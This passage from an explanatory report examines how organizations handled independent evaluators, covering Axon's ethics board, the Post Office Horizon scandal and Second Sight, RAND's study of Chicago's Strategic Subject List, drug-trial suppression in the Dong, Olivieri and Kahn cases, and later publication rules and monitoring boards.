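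Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice before and had every right to do so. But they objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they thought it was "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings. Axon paused the project within days, and Smith conceded that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it "to move quickly", Police Magazine reported.

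Neither side could settle the argument over the drone itself because nobody had tested one. Axon later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only incidents in which police killed someone. The former board members feared that police would use force more often because firing from a distance would feel less serious to the operator. The best argument for the minority who voted in favor is probably that a well-controlled pilot might have measured this effect, which a count of past deaths can't do.

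The resignations temporarily stopped the plan but also ended the arrangement that had made it visible. In September 2022, Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its executive vice presidents. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and could not find the old board's reports on Axon's website. The nine former members published their reasons for the vote in the Policing Project's *Axon’s Project ION* (2023), so the company could not keep their advice from the public. But they had lost their early view of Axon's plans, which they had called unparalleled in their resignation statement.

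In 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and it bought a Belgian drone maker. That September it told The Markup that it was still at an early stage and had no product for sale. Unarmed police drones have meanwhile become a large business for the company. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck (2026), *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*.

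Axon eventually departed even from the advice it had accepted. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognize faces from a watchlist of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. The technology may have improved in six years, and Axon may have changed its mind in good faith, but the board that had persuaded it to stop no longer existed to assess whether the reasons still applied.

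### Second Sight and the Post Office

By the time Britain's Post Office came into conflict with the evaluators of its Horizon accounting system, people had already gone to prison on evidence from that system. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, had recorded transactions in post office branches since 1999. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed managers whom the Post Office required to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Many insisted that Horizon was reporting shortfalls that did not exist. English law allows organizations to bring their own prosecutions, and the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. An adverse finding about the software would therefore also cast doubt on the Post Office's conduct in court.

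In 2012, under pressure from a group of MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants led by Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson. The Post Office paid the firm and controlled most of the documents it needed, but the MPs and a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, had accepted the choice.

Second Sight delivered an interim report on 8 July 2013, after looking closely at four complaints. The accountants wrote that they had so far found no evidence of "system wide (systemic) problems" with the software. They also reported that the Post Office had told them of two defects that had affected 76 branches, and they criticized its investigations and its support for sub-postmasters. In public the Post Office emphasized the first finding, which Second Sight's cautious wording made easy to do. The finding was accurate, but a review of four complaints could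 not show that a system used in more than 11,000 branches was sound, and a fault need not be systemic to make one person's accounts wrong. The Metropolitan Police later reframed its error rates in a similar way.

The Post Office's lawyers took the defects more seriously. A week after the interim report, Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised on its prosecutions, warned that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had known of bugs in Horizon but not disclosed them when giving expert evidence for the Post Office. Clarke advised against using Jenkins as a witness again. The Post Office soon almost stopped bringing new prosecutions based on Horizon, but it kept defending the old convictions. Lawyers for the sub-postmasters did not see Clarke's advice until 2020.

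Meanwhile, the Post Office set up a mediation scheme, in which Second Sight would report on about 150 individual complaints. A working group under Anthony Hooper, a retired appeal judge, supervised it. The accountants' conclusions grew harsher. In a report leaked to the BBC in September 2014, they described Horizon as not fit for purpose in some branches. In February 2015 Henderson told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office was withholding its prosecution files. Second Sight needed those files to properly examine whether prosecutors had charged people without first finding out why money appeared to be missing.

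The Post Office closed the working group on 10 March 2015 and gave Second Sight notice. It said it had finished its own investigations and would offer mediation in all remaining cases that did not involve a conviction, so the group was no longer needed. This explanation is weak, because Second Sight's findings mattered most in the excluded cases. Minutes the BBC reported in 2024 also show that a committee of directors had discussed ending the firm's role as early as April 2014. Second Sight still completed its final report in April 2015. The Post Office rejected the report's main criticisms and continued to call Horizon robust.

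Alan Bates, who had founded the campaign group, then sued the Post Office with 554 other claimants. Unlike Second Sight, the judge could order the Post Office to produce documents, including Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had caused them many times. He called the original version of the system "not remotely robust". The Post Office had by then agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

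The criminal courts followed in April 2021, when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon, and that prosecuting these people at all had been an affront to the conscience of the court. Individual appeals would have taken many more years, so in May 2024 Parliament passed an act that overturned most of the remaining convictions at once.

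A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, another retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that senior Post Office staff knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system was capable of error, while the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The first volume covers the harm to sub-postmasters and compensation, and leaves for later who was responsible, including for the treatment of Second Sight.

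Evidence at the inquiry included a 2013 note by Paula Vennells, then the Post Office's chief executive, about the departure of its general counsel, who had managed the relationship with Second Sight. Vennells wrote that the lawyer had possibly put professional integrity above the interests of the business. If the note reflects how senior managers thought, Second Sight had little chance of a fair hearing from them, however good its evidence.

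The High Court's judgment came more than six years after the interim report, and the Court of Appeal's ruling almost eight years after it. Ending Second Sight's engagement did not cause all of that delay, since the firm had no power to overturn a conviction. But it left the sub-postmasters without the only outside investigator who had some access to the Post Office's files.

### Chicago's reply that RAND had tested an old version

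The Chicago Police Department argued that its evaluators' results no longer mattered, but it did not edit their work or dismiss them. In 2013 the department had begun using the Strategic Subject List, a computer-generated list of people at high risk of becoming involved in gun violence. The first version identified 426 people, largely from their links to homicide victims through shared arrests. Police commanders were supposed to use the list to decide whom to approach with warnings and offers of help. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded the pilot and paid RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to evaluate it.

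Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at RAND, published the results in *Predictions put into practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, matching them on characteristics such as their criminal records. They also looked for a change in the city's homicide trend after the pilot began.

The researchers found no sign that the list had saved lives. People on it were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, and the citywide trend did not change. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases, and reported that commanders had received little guidance on what else to do with it.

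The list did have some predictive value. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were among the 426 people on it, so it left out more than 99 percent of victims. But a random group of 426 people in a city of 2.7 million would include about 0.06 homicide victims on average. People on the list were therefore roughly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, though a figure based on three deaths is very uncertain. The model identified a group in real danger, but probably no better than a search for people with similar arrest records would have. The department also had no effective plan for protecting the people on the list.

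The department replied, correctly, that RAND had studied the first version of the model and that the department was now using a much improved fifth version. The later models relied less on shared arrests and more on a person's own record, such as how often they had been shot and their age at their latest arrest. RAND's study was also published more than two years after the period it covered.

"You evaluated an old version" is a fair answer if the organization has changed the part that failed and can show that the new one works better. The Metropolitan Police eventually had such evidence, because an outside laboratory had tested its newer facial recognition software. Chicago had changed its model, so RAND's matched comparison could not measure how well the fifth version predicted shootings, but the police department offered no comparable test of that version. The department had said that more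 than 70 percent of the people shot in early 2016 were on its list. But by then it was scoring nearly 400,000 people, about one Chicagoan in seven, including everyone arrested and fingerprinted in recent years. A simple list of people with recent arrests might have included as many victims.

The reply also did not address RAND's most troubling result. If officers were treating people at risk of being shot as suspects, a more accurate model would not stop them, and might encourage them by making the list seem more trustworthy. To answer that criticism, the department needed to show that it had changed its training and instructions. If it had done so, the study's age would have been a good defense on this point too.

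It also matters who caused the gap between the version evaluated and the current one. Any organization that updates its software often can call every evaluation out of date, because careful research takes longer than an update. A fair-minded organization would give the evaluators the new version and the data to repeat their analysis. An organization that withholds the current version, or advertises favorable results from the old one, has little right to complain that the criticism is out of date.

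Chicago retired the Strategic Subject List and its successor model in November 2019. In an advisory published the following January, the city's inspector general criticized the program for unreliable risk scores, poorly trained officers and inadequate controls on who could see the data. The office also objected that the scores could count arrests against people who had not been convicted. These criticisms covered the later versions as well, and the concern about training was similar to what RAND had reported about the first version.

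## How did drug companies try to stop unwelcome trial results?

Chicago's police department could do little about RAND's evaluation except respond after it was published. A drug company that pays for a clinical trial can often step in much sooner, because it may write the contract, supply the drug and hold the data. In the 1990s, three companies used these powers against researchers whose results they disliked.

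### Who does what in an industry-funded trial

In a drug trial, the deploying organization is the sponsor, the company that pays for the trial. The sponsor is usually the drug's maker, and it wants regulators to approve the drug or doctors to prescribe it. The commissioned evaluator is the investigator, typically a doctor or pharmacist at a university, who runs the trial and reports the results.

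The university or hospital employs the investigator and may have to approve the contract. Its research ethics board is responsible for protecting the trial's participants. A journal sends the investigator's manuscript to outside experts and decides whether to publish it. The journal has no obligation to the sponsor, but it can't publish a paper that the investigator withdraws.

Unlike the evaluators of weapons scanners and police software, investigators also have a duty to tell patients about new risks. Patients agree to take an experimental drug based on what the investigator has told them about its risks. If the investigator learns of a new risk and does not tell them, their consent is no longer informed.

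### Betty Dong and Synthroid

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. In the late 1980s it dominated a market that grew to $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that rival versions were not equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no approved standard for testing equivalence. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare Synthroid with three competitors. She must have seemed a safe choice, since the year before she had published a letter favoring Synthroid. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, reports that both sides expected Synthroid to win.

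Under the contract Dong signed in May 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". UCSF's rules forbade such a veto. They allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment and another 60 if it wanted to file a patent. But until 1993 the university did not generally require a central office to review such contracts, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

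The study had 24 patients, according to Sternberg (1997) in *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas*. They took Synthroid, another brand and two generics in random order, each for at least six weeks, and the main researchers did not know which product each patient was taking. For each product, the team measured how much thyroid hormone reached the blood, how high the level rose and how soon it peaked. The FDA's general test treats two products as bioequivalent if the ratio between them lies between 0.8 and 1.25 with 90 percent confidence. Dong and colleagues found ratios between 0.95 and 1.07.

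Dong sent the results at the end of 1990 to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed faults, including failures to do things the contract had never required, and complained to UCSF's chancellor and all the vice chancellors. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor problems. When it asked Boots for specific allegations of misconduct, Boots did not respond.

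In April 1994 Dong submitted the paper to JAMA, which accepted it in November and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. She withdrew it twelve days before that date. One university lawyer had told her that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one said that UCSF would not defend her or her co-authors if Boots sued. Her senior co-author said he had twice been warned of a possible lawsuit if sales suffered, which the company denied. Boots also had more at stake by then because it was trying to sell its drug business. BASF, a German chemical company, bought the business in March 1995 for $1.4 billion.

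In July 1995 company employees published Dong's data without acknowledging the people who had collected them. The lead author, Gilbert Mayor, was an associate editor of the journal that printed the article. Mayor's team agreed that the four products were equivalent on the original analysis, but concluded that they were not therapeutically equivalent after adjusting for each patient's starting hormone level. Dong's group had rejected that adjustment, partly because it produced negative hormone values, which are impossible. The competing analysis suppressed the result more effectively than an ordinary rebuttal would have. It gave doctors the company's interpretation of the data while the veto stopped the researchers from publishing theirs, and it made other journals unlikely to accept a paper whose data were already in print.

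The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote to the FDA about it. That November the FDA told Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now sold Synthroid, that it had broken the law by misbranding the drug. The FDA objected to the company's claim that one of its studies showed Synthroid was superior. The study had followed healthy volunteers for 48 hours, although levothyroxine has a half-life of more than seven days. The FDA also noted that Knoll had Dong's much more suitable study and had not disclosed it. Eighteen days later, Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it unchanged on 16 April 1997, alongside a letter of apology from Knoll and another letter disputing the conclusions.

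The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost to American consumers at more than $2 billion. Dong's team had estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other products would save $356 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over the six years of delay. Consumers would have saved that much only if every patient had switched at once, so the figure should be read as an upper limit. Knoll settled the class actions that consumers brought against it.

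Dong's main finding has held up fairly well. Since 2004 the FDA has accepted some generic versions as equivalent to particular brands, according to the American Thyroid Association, though the association and other specialist societies consider the FDA's method flawed. They want regulators to compare products by their effect on thyrotropin, the pituitary hormone that doctors use to adjust the dose. Rennie conceded that individual patients' thyrotropin levels had differed between products in Dong's study even though the averages were similar, and Dong's team claimed only that the products were interchangeable for most patients. Wartofsky's long critique of the study, *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations* (1997), was possible only because the study had finally been published that year.

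The company's money had made some of these experts less useful during the dispute. The American Thyroid Association got more than 60 percent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. After a debate, its members narrowly voted against asking Knoll to release the paper, but agreed to tell drug companies to drop such clauses from contracts.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

The company's silence put Dong's patients in no particular danger, but Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, thought silence would endanger hers. They had thalassemia, an inherited disease that requires regular transfusions, which gradually overload the body with iron and damage major organs. The standard treatment, deferoxamine, removes iron but is so burdensome that some patients won't use it. Deferiprone, which patients can swallow, looked like a welcome alternative. In 1993, the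 Canadian drug company Apotex agreed to sponsor trials of it.

The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), which three professors wrote for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). Its judgments warrant some caution because CAUT had helped pay for Olivieri's legal battles, and Apotex, the hospital and the University of Toronto declined to take part in the inquiry. But the report quotes the contracts and Apotex's letters at length.

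Olivieri's agreements with Apotex differed on confidentiality. The April 1993 contract, for a randomized trial comparing deferiprone with deferoxamine, required the investigators to keep everything they learned "secret and confidential" until a year after the contract ended, and to publish nothing without the "prior written approval of Apotex". Yet the trial's protocol encouraged them to publish and let Apotex only review their papers beforehand. A second trial followed patients who had been taking the drug for years, and its contract, signed in October 1995, had no confidentiality clause. University policy let sponsors ban publication for twelve months, so the 1993 contract would probably have passed a review.

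By February 1996, 12 of the 19 patients in the long-term trial had liver iron that was rising or had settled at an undesirable level. In three, it had settled above 15 milligrams per gram of liver, a level associated with a greatly increased risk of complications and death. Olivieri and her collaborator Gary Brittenham concluded that the drug was losing its effect. Michael Spino, who was responsible for the project at Apotex, thought that about 75 percent of the patients were responding adequately. He added that the patients in the trial had been unable or unwilling to use the standard treatment, so even a partial response was worth having. That is a reasonable argument for continuing to offer the drug, but it doesn't justify keeping patients ignorant of how well it was working.

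The chair of the hospital's ethics board told Olivieri to revise the consent form and inform the regulator and the patients' doctors. On 20 May she sent the board and Apotex a draft letter to patients, in which she explained that iron had stayed at acceptable levels "in only a minority" of those in the long-term trial. Four days later, Apotex ended both Toronto trials and demanded the return of its drug. In a voicemail, Spino told Olivieri that if she tried to convey this claim to patients, "you will be subject to legal action". In June he told Brittenham that Apotex "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients".

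Apotex later gave regulators a different reason for stopping the trials, saying Olivieri had seriously violated the protocols. CAUT found this unconvincing because Apotex had been negotiating to extend the randomized trial until days before it ended both trials. The inquiry took no position on whether any violations had damaged the data.

Apotex based its threat mainly on the confidentiality clause in the randomized trial's contract. But Olivieri had found the risk in the other trial, whose contract had no such clause. Her lawyers apparently never pointed this out, relying instead on the public interest in disclosure. The inquiry could not discover why. A threat can evidently work, or at least take up a good deal of the recipient's time, even when the contract behind it does not cover the finding.

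Olivieri went ahead anyway. She had told patients and their doctors by late July, and she met the Canadian regulator on 14 August, the same day Apotex's lawyers sent another warning. In December she presented results from both trials at the American Society of Hematology's annual meeting. She could take these risks because the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organization for doctors, had agreed to cover her if Apotex sued. Senior scientists at Oxford and Harvard had helped persuade the association's lawyers that she had to publish.

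Her employers did much less. The dean of medicine asked Apotex to stop threatening her, but the threats continued. The dean also arranged for some patients to keep getting the drug through an emergency program. The hospital told her that it supported publication, then treated the matter as a scientific disagreement between two parties. Neither institution gave her effective help until early 1999. Meanwhile, the university was negotiating a donation from Apotex. In 1998 they agreed in principle on $30 million, including money for the teaching hospitals. The donation was a reason to avoid a fight with Apotex, though it is hard to prove that it influenced anyone.

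In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second risk, that deferiprone might worsen liver scarring. She informed patients and regulators despite further warnings, and began moving her patients back to deferoxamine. She published both concerns in the New England Journal of Medicine in August 1998.

The hospital then commissioned a review from Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba. In December 1998 Naimark faulted Olivieri for failing to report the second risk promptly to the ethics board. CAUT later concluded that she had no such duty, because Apotex had already ended the trials and the board had no authority over ordinary treatment. Neither inquiry heard from both sides. Olivieri refused to cooperate with Naimark, partly because Apotex had donated to his university while he was its president.

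But a worse problem with Naimark's review was that it relied on Gideon Koren, Olivieri's co-investigator. Koren had assured Olivieri that he agreed with her about the loss of effect, while Apotex understood that he agreed with the company. He later published favorable results from the trials without disclosing that Apotex had funded his research. He also sent journalists and colleagues anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters, and denied sending them until DNA evidence identified him.

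The hospital removed Olivieri as head of her program in January 1999. Later that month, after the university and several outside scientists intervened, it restored her authority over patient care and research and promised financial support if Apotex sued her. The hospital still sent complaints about her care of patients to Ontario's medical regulator, which cleared her in December 2001 and called her use of liver biopsies "commendable". That decision carries some weight because the hospital had chosen to take its complaints to the regulator.

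Olivieri had good support for her claim that deferiprone lost its effect, but the evidence on scarring is more contested. An English group reported in 1996 that the drug alone kept iron at a safe level in only a minority of patients who depended on transfusions. In an analysis of the 26 patients who had spent at least two years in her randomized trial, deferiprone was also significantly less effective than deferoxamine. In 2002 another group found no progression of scarring in patients who had taken the drug for years, and Olivieri and several colleagues disputed that finding in print.

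Regulators eventually approved the drug. *Polymeric nanocarriers for the treatment of systemic iron overload*, a scientific review, dates its European license to 1999, with special conditions until 2002, and its American approval to 2011. The FDA initially approved it for patients whose existing treatment was not working well enough. So Spino was probably right that some patients would benefit from having the option, and Olivieri was probably right that many could not safely rely on it alone.

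### James Kahn and Remune

The science was less in doubt in James Kahn's dispute with the Immune Response Corporation of California. The company made Remune, an inactivated form of HIV, and hoped it would strengthen patients' defenses when added to standard drugs. In 1995 it engaged Kahn, a doctor at UCSF, to lead a trial, with Stephen Lagakos of Harvard as the statistician. They enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 American medical centers. Half received Remune and half a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. The trial mainly tested whether Remune slowed the disease or prevented deaths.

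In May 1999 an independent board monitoring the results saw no benefit from the treatment and little chance that one would appear, and the study's leaders agreed to stop five months early. According to a UCSF statement (2000), the company held the data from the patients' final visits and would release them only if the researchers included extra analyses of its choosing. It also demanded the right to approve all publications. Kahn and Lagakos refused and wrote their paper from the interim data, which they estimated covered 95 percent of the confirmed cases of disease progression.

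Kahn gave the company the manuscript in July 2000. In September the company began arbitration to block publication, but JAMA published the paper on 1 November. The company also wanted $7 million to $10 million from Kahn and the university for the financial harm it said publication would cause. In a March 2001 newsletter, the law firm Wiggin & Dana described this as a claim that Kahn and the university had violated their confidentiality obligations. The university counterclaimed, arguing that its agreements gave it the right to publish and that the company had wrongfully withheld the final data.

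Withholding data is in some ways cleverer than a veto, because the sponsor can then criticize the paper as incomplete. A company representative quoted by i-Base, an HIV information service, said Kahn had "cherry-picked his data". BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* reports the company's further complaint that the doctors at all the trial sites should have reviewed the paper first. But Lagakos said the company had refused to provide the doctors' addresses.

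The company had one substantive objection. BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news* describes a group of 250 patients in whom the company saw less virus and a better immune response with Remune. The researchers had planned to study this group from the start, so the company had not picked it after seeing the results. However, the JAMA paper reported no significant difference in viral load or immune cell counts within the group. Even if the company's analysis was right, better laboratory results in 250 people would not show that Remune kept patients healthy, which the full trial had tested directly.

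Kahn's null result was therefore sound for patients like those in the trial. The missing data could still have told doctors more about adverse reactions and how patients responded to different HIV drugs. The company gained little from the fight. Its shares fell 23 percent when it announced the arbitration, reducing its market value by $39 million, though investors may have been reacting as much to the paper as to the dispute.

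### Why some results came out sooner

The table counts the delay from the point at which the researchers had their main result.

| | Dong | Olivieri | Kahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's levers | Publication veto, feared lawsuit, rival analysis | Legal threats, ending the trials, cutting off the drug | Withheld data, arbitration, claim for damages |
| Who defended the researcher | UCSF at first, then nobody with money | Doctors' defence organization; employers only from 1999 | UCSF |
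| Delay | 6 years 4 months | 10 months to a conference, 2½ years to a full paper | About 18 months |
| What released the result | Press coverage and FDA pressure | Legal cover and her own decision | University's support and the researchers' decision |

The sponsor did not cause all of this delay, since any trial takes a while to write up. Kahn published within four months of showing the company his manuscript. Arguments over Dong's drafts took more than three years before she submitted anything, and the veto then delayed her accepted paper by another 27 months.

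Dong and Kahn both worked for UCSF, which refused to defend Dong in 1995 but fought for Kahn in 2000, when a vice chancellor called full disclosure and academic freedom "nonnegotiable". The embarrassment of the first case may have made the university more determined, but it also believed that its contracts allowed publication this time. Olivieri had signed a restrictive contract and lacked her employers' protection, but she published because someone else had promised to pay for her defence. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a researcher's legal backing matters about as much as the wording of the contract.

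### Was the sponsor entitled to silence the finding?

A researcher whose findings about a drug are correct may still have signed away the right to publish them. Rennie describes two views of Dong's contract. One is that she was bound by the veto she had agreed to, even though she had broken university rules by signing. The other is that the company knew it was hiring a university researcher with a duty to publish, and that a court might not have upheld a clause that defeated the purpose of the research. Rennie, a deputy editor at JAMA, which had lost the paper, plainly preferred the second view. UCSF could have asked a judge to decide before anyone published. It raised the idea with the researchers, but they feared a long lawsuit and were not sure the university would stand by them, so nobody tested the clause in court.

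Knoll's president told the Wall Street Journal that he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". This is the sponsors' most serious argument, because bad research can hurt patients as well as sales. But prior review and a right of reply would largely address that concern without a veto, which lets the party with the most to lose decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish.

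Olivieri's case for speaking was stronger than Dong's, and it did not depend on her being right. CAUT argued that an investigator with reasonable grounds to think she has found a risk must tell the participants, even if others disagree. A false alarm may scare patients away from a useful drug, but the remedy is to give them both opinions, and Olivieri had offered to include Apotex's letters with her report to the ethics board. Even if Apotex was right about deferiprone, it should not have threatened her for warning people who were taking the drug.

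Terms like these were common. Rennie cites a survey of American research centers run jointly by universities and industry, in which 35 percent of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53 percent let it delay them. In another survey, of about 2,100 life scientists, roughly 5 percent said they had held back results for more than six months to slow the spread of undesired findings. The survey did not show how often the sponsor, rather than the scientist, was responsible for the delay. Medical journals and universities later tightened their rules on contracts and publication, partly in response to these disputes.

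## Which rules did medicine adopt, and have they worked?

In the years after the Dong, Olivieri and Kahn disputes, medical journals, universities and the US Congress tried to take away the powers sponsors had used in them. Some of the new rules restrict what a contract may contain. Others require companies to announce a trial before it starts and post its results when it ends, whatever the contract allows.

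### The journals' conditions

In 2001 the editors of eleven medical journals, including JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, published a joint statement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose submission rules many other journals follow, later reposted it as *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007). The statement cited Rennie's editorial about Dong and the paper that Kahn had fought to publish.

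The editors announced that they would not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They wanted contracts to give researchers a substantial say in the study's design, access to the raw data, responsibility for the analysis and the right to publish. A sponsor could still review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to allow time to file for patents. Authors would have to disclose the sponsor's role, and many of the editors would ask the responsible author to sign a statement confirming that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

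A journal enforces this rule mainly by refusing the paper, which is what a company hoping to bury a result wants. Applied literally, the rule would have required JAMA to reject Dong's paper, because her contract contained a veto. The rule can only work earlier, when the parties sign the contract and nobody knows the result. A company that expects a favorable result will want a good journal to publish it, so it has to give up its veto before it learns whether it will need one.

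That works only if the company cares about publishing in these journals and the editors learn what the contract says. The detailed requirements that accompanied the statement were weaker than the statement itself. They encouraged editors to look at protocols and contracts, and said that editors "may choose not to consider" an article if the sponsor had asserted control over publication. A journal that relies on a signed declaration trusts the author to describe the contract accurately.

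The editors also knew that researchers had little bargaining power. In 2000, commercial firms that run trials for drug companies received 60 percent of the industry's research grants in the United States, and academics received 40 percent. Because a sponsor could easily find someone else to accept its terms, many academics agreed to conditions that the editors called "draconian."

### What universities said they would sign

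Universities are better placed than journals to refuse a bad clause because they can read the contract before the trial starts. UCSF's rules already forbade a veto like the one in Dong's contract, but nobody in the central administration was required to check contracts for one. In 2005, Michelle Mello and colleagues published a survey on whether other universities would check for such clauses and refuse them.

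Mello's team approached 122 US medical schools and questioned the administrators who negotiate trial contracts with industry. Of the 107 schools that took part, about 85 percent said they would not approve terms that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, according to the summary in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016). California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reports that 93 percent would refuse to let a company block publication of negative results. So most schools had ruled out the clause used to silence Dong, but about 16 had not ruled out letting sponsors revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Schools had no common standard on other restrictive terms, as Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia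 Relationship* (2005) reports, and 17 percent had been in disputes with companies over access to data.

These were administrators' accounts of their own standards, and an administrator has little reason to admit to a reporter or researcher that the office would sign a gag clause. In an earlier survey, published in 2002, Duke University researchers asked 108 medical schools what their contracts contained. At the median school, only 1 percent of agreements required that a multi-hospital study's authors have independent access to all the data, Duke Health reported. For institutions that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50 percent. Most contracts did secure access to the data from the researcher's own hospital, and many institutions wrongly assumed that this was enough. A doctor at one of the 77 centers in Kahn's trial could have had every local record and still not known whether the treatment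 worked.

### What the trial documents contained

A more direct method is to read the protocols, the plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee before a trial begins. Outsiders rarely see them. Peter Gøtzsche, then at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, and several colleagues used Danish protocols after failing to get access to British ones.

Gøtzsche (2006) reports on 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 protocols contained other constraints on publication. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published articles mentioned these terms. The editors' statement made no visible difference to the protocols that Danish committees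 approved. In 2004, three years after the statement, 41 of 44 protocols contained constraints, compared with 40 of the 44 older ones.

Kasenda and colleagues looked at a much larger sample. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada gave them access to 647 protocols for randomized trials with some industry involvement, all approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those, or 86 percent, the company had the right to disapprove or at least review any manuscript.

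This figure covers both vetoes and mere review. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count them separately, but the wording in the protocols was too ambiguous. The journal editors had accepted a period of review as legitimate, so an unknown share of the 393 agreements may have been harmless. Because the figure includes review, it does not contradict Mello's survey, which concerned another country and asked specifically about control. Still, an investigator who can't tell from the protocol whether the company may block a paper will probably be cautious, and a company lawyer can exploit the doubt.

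Readers of the published articles learned even less. For 268 published trials with an accessible agreement, 197 articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction. The researchers may have forgotten the clause or thought it a formality, but the journals' disclosure rule had still failed. Companies could also influence the text more gently, since two thirds of all the published articles had at least one company employee as an author.

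We don't know from the study how often sponsors used these rights to stop a paper, because the team did not ask the investigators. About 61 percent of trials with a restriction reached a journal, compared with 72 percent of those without one. That is the direction one would expect if sponsors blocked some papers, but only 39 trials had no restriction, and chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. Across the whole sample, trials sponsored by companies and trials sponsored by investigators were equally likely to reach a journal, at 60 percent, which suggests that vetoes were not the main reason for missing results. Two trials in five had no full article more than nine years after an ethics committee approved them, and many of those probably went unpublished because nobody finished writing them up.

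These protocols are more than twenty years old, and contracts may well have improved since.

### Monitoring boards

Contract clauses mostly matter after a trial has ended. During the trial, a sponsor that can see the results can stop early to avoid bad news, or announce good news when the results look best. The usual protection is a data and safety monitoring board, also called a data monitoring committee. KFF Health News describes its members as independent medical experts who provide an extra check on the data. The board periodically compares the trial groups, while the company and the doctors don't know who is receiving which treatment. It then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. Such a board advised on Kahn's trial.

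A monitoring board reduces the sponsor's control over the data but doesn't control what the sponsor tells the public. Boards normally advise in confidence, but in March 2021 one found a way to correct a company within a day.

### AstraZeneca's outdated figure

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective against symptomatic disease in a trial in the United States, Chile and Peru. The company had counted 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. The US National Institutes of Health also publicized the result.

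Late that night the trial's monitoring board told AstraZeneca and two government agencies that it was concerned about the announcement. The agencies were BARDA, which was helping to pay for the vaccine, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), where the board was an independent group, according to WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021). Shortly after midnight NIAID said publicly that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, which "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data". It urged the company to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures as quickly as possible.

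The board's letter soon leaked to the New York Times. According to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), the board had written that the available data put efficacy closer to 69 to 74 percent. AstraZeneca replied that the 79 percent figure came from a prespecified interim analysis of data up to 17 February. It added, according to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021), that a preliminary look at the fuller data was "consistent" with that result. On 25 March, three days after the first announcement, the company published the fuller analysis, which put efficacy at 76 percent based on 190 cases.

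The correction was small, and one can estimate what lay behind it. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the risk of illness:

efficacy = 1 − (risk in the vaccine group ÷ risk in the placebo group)

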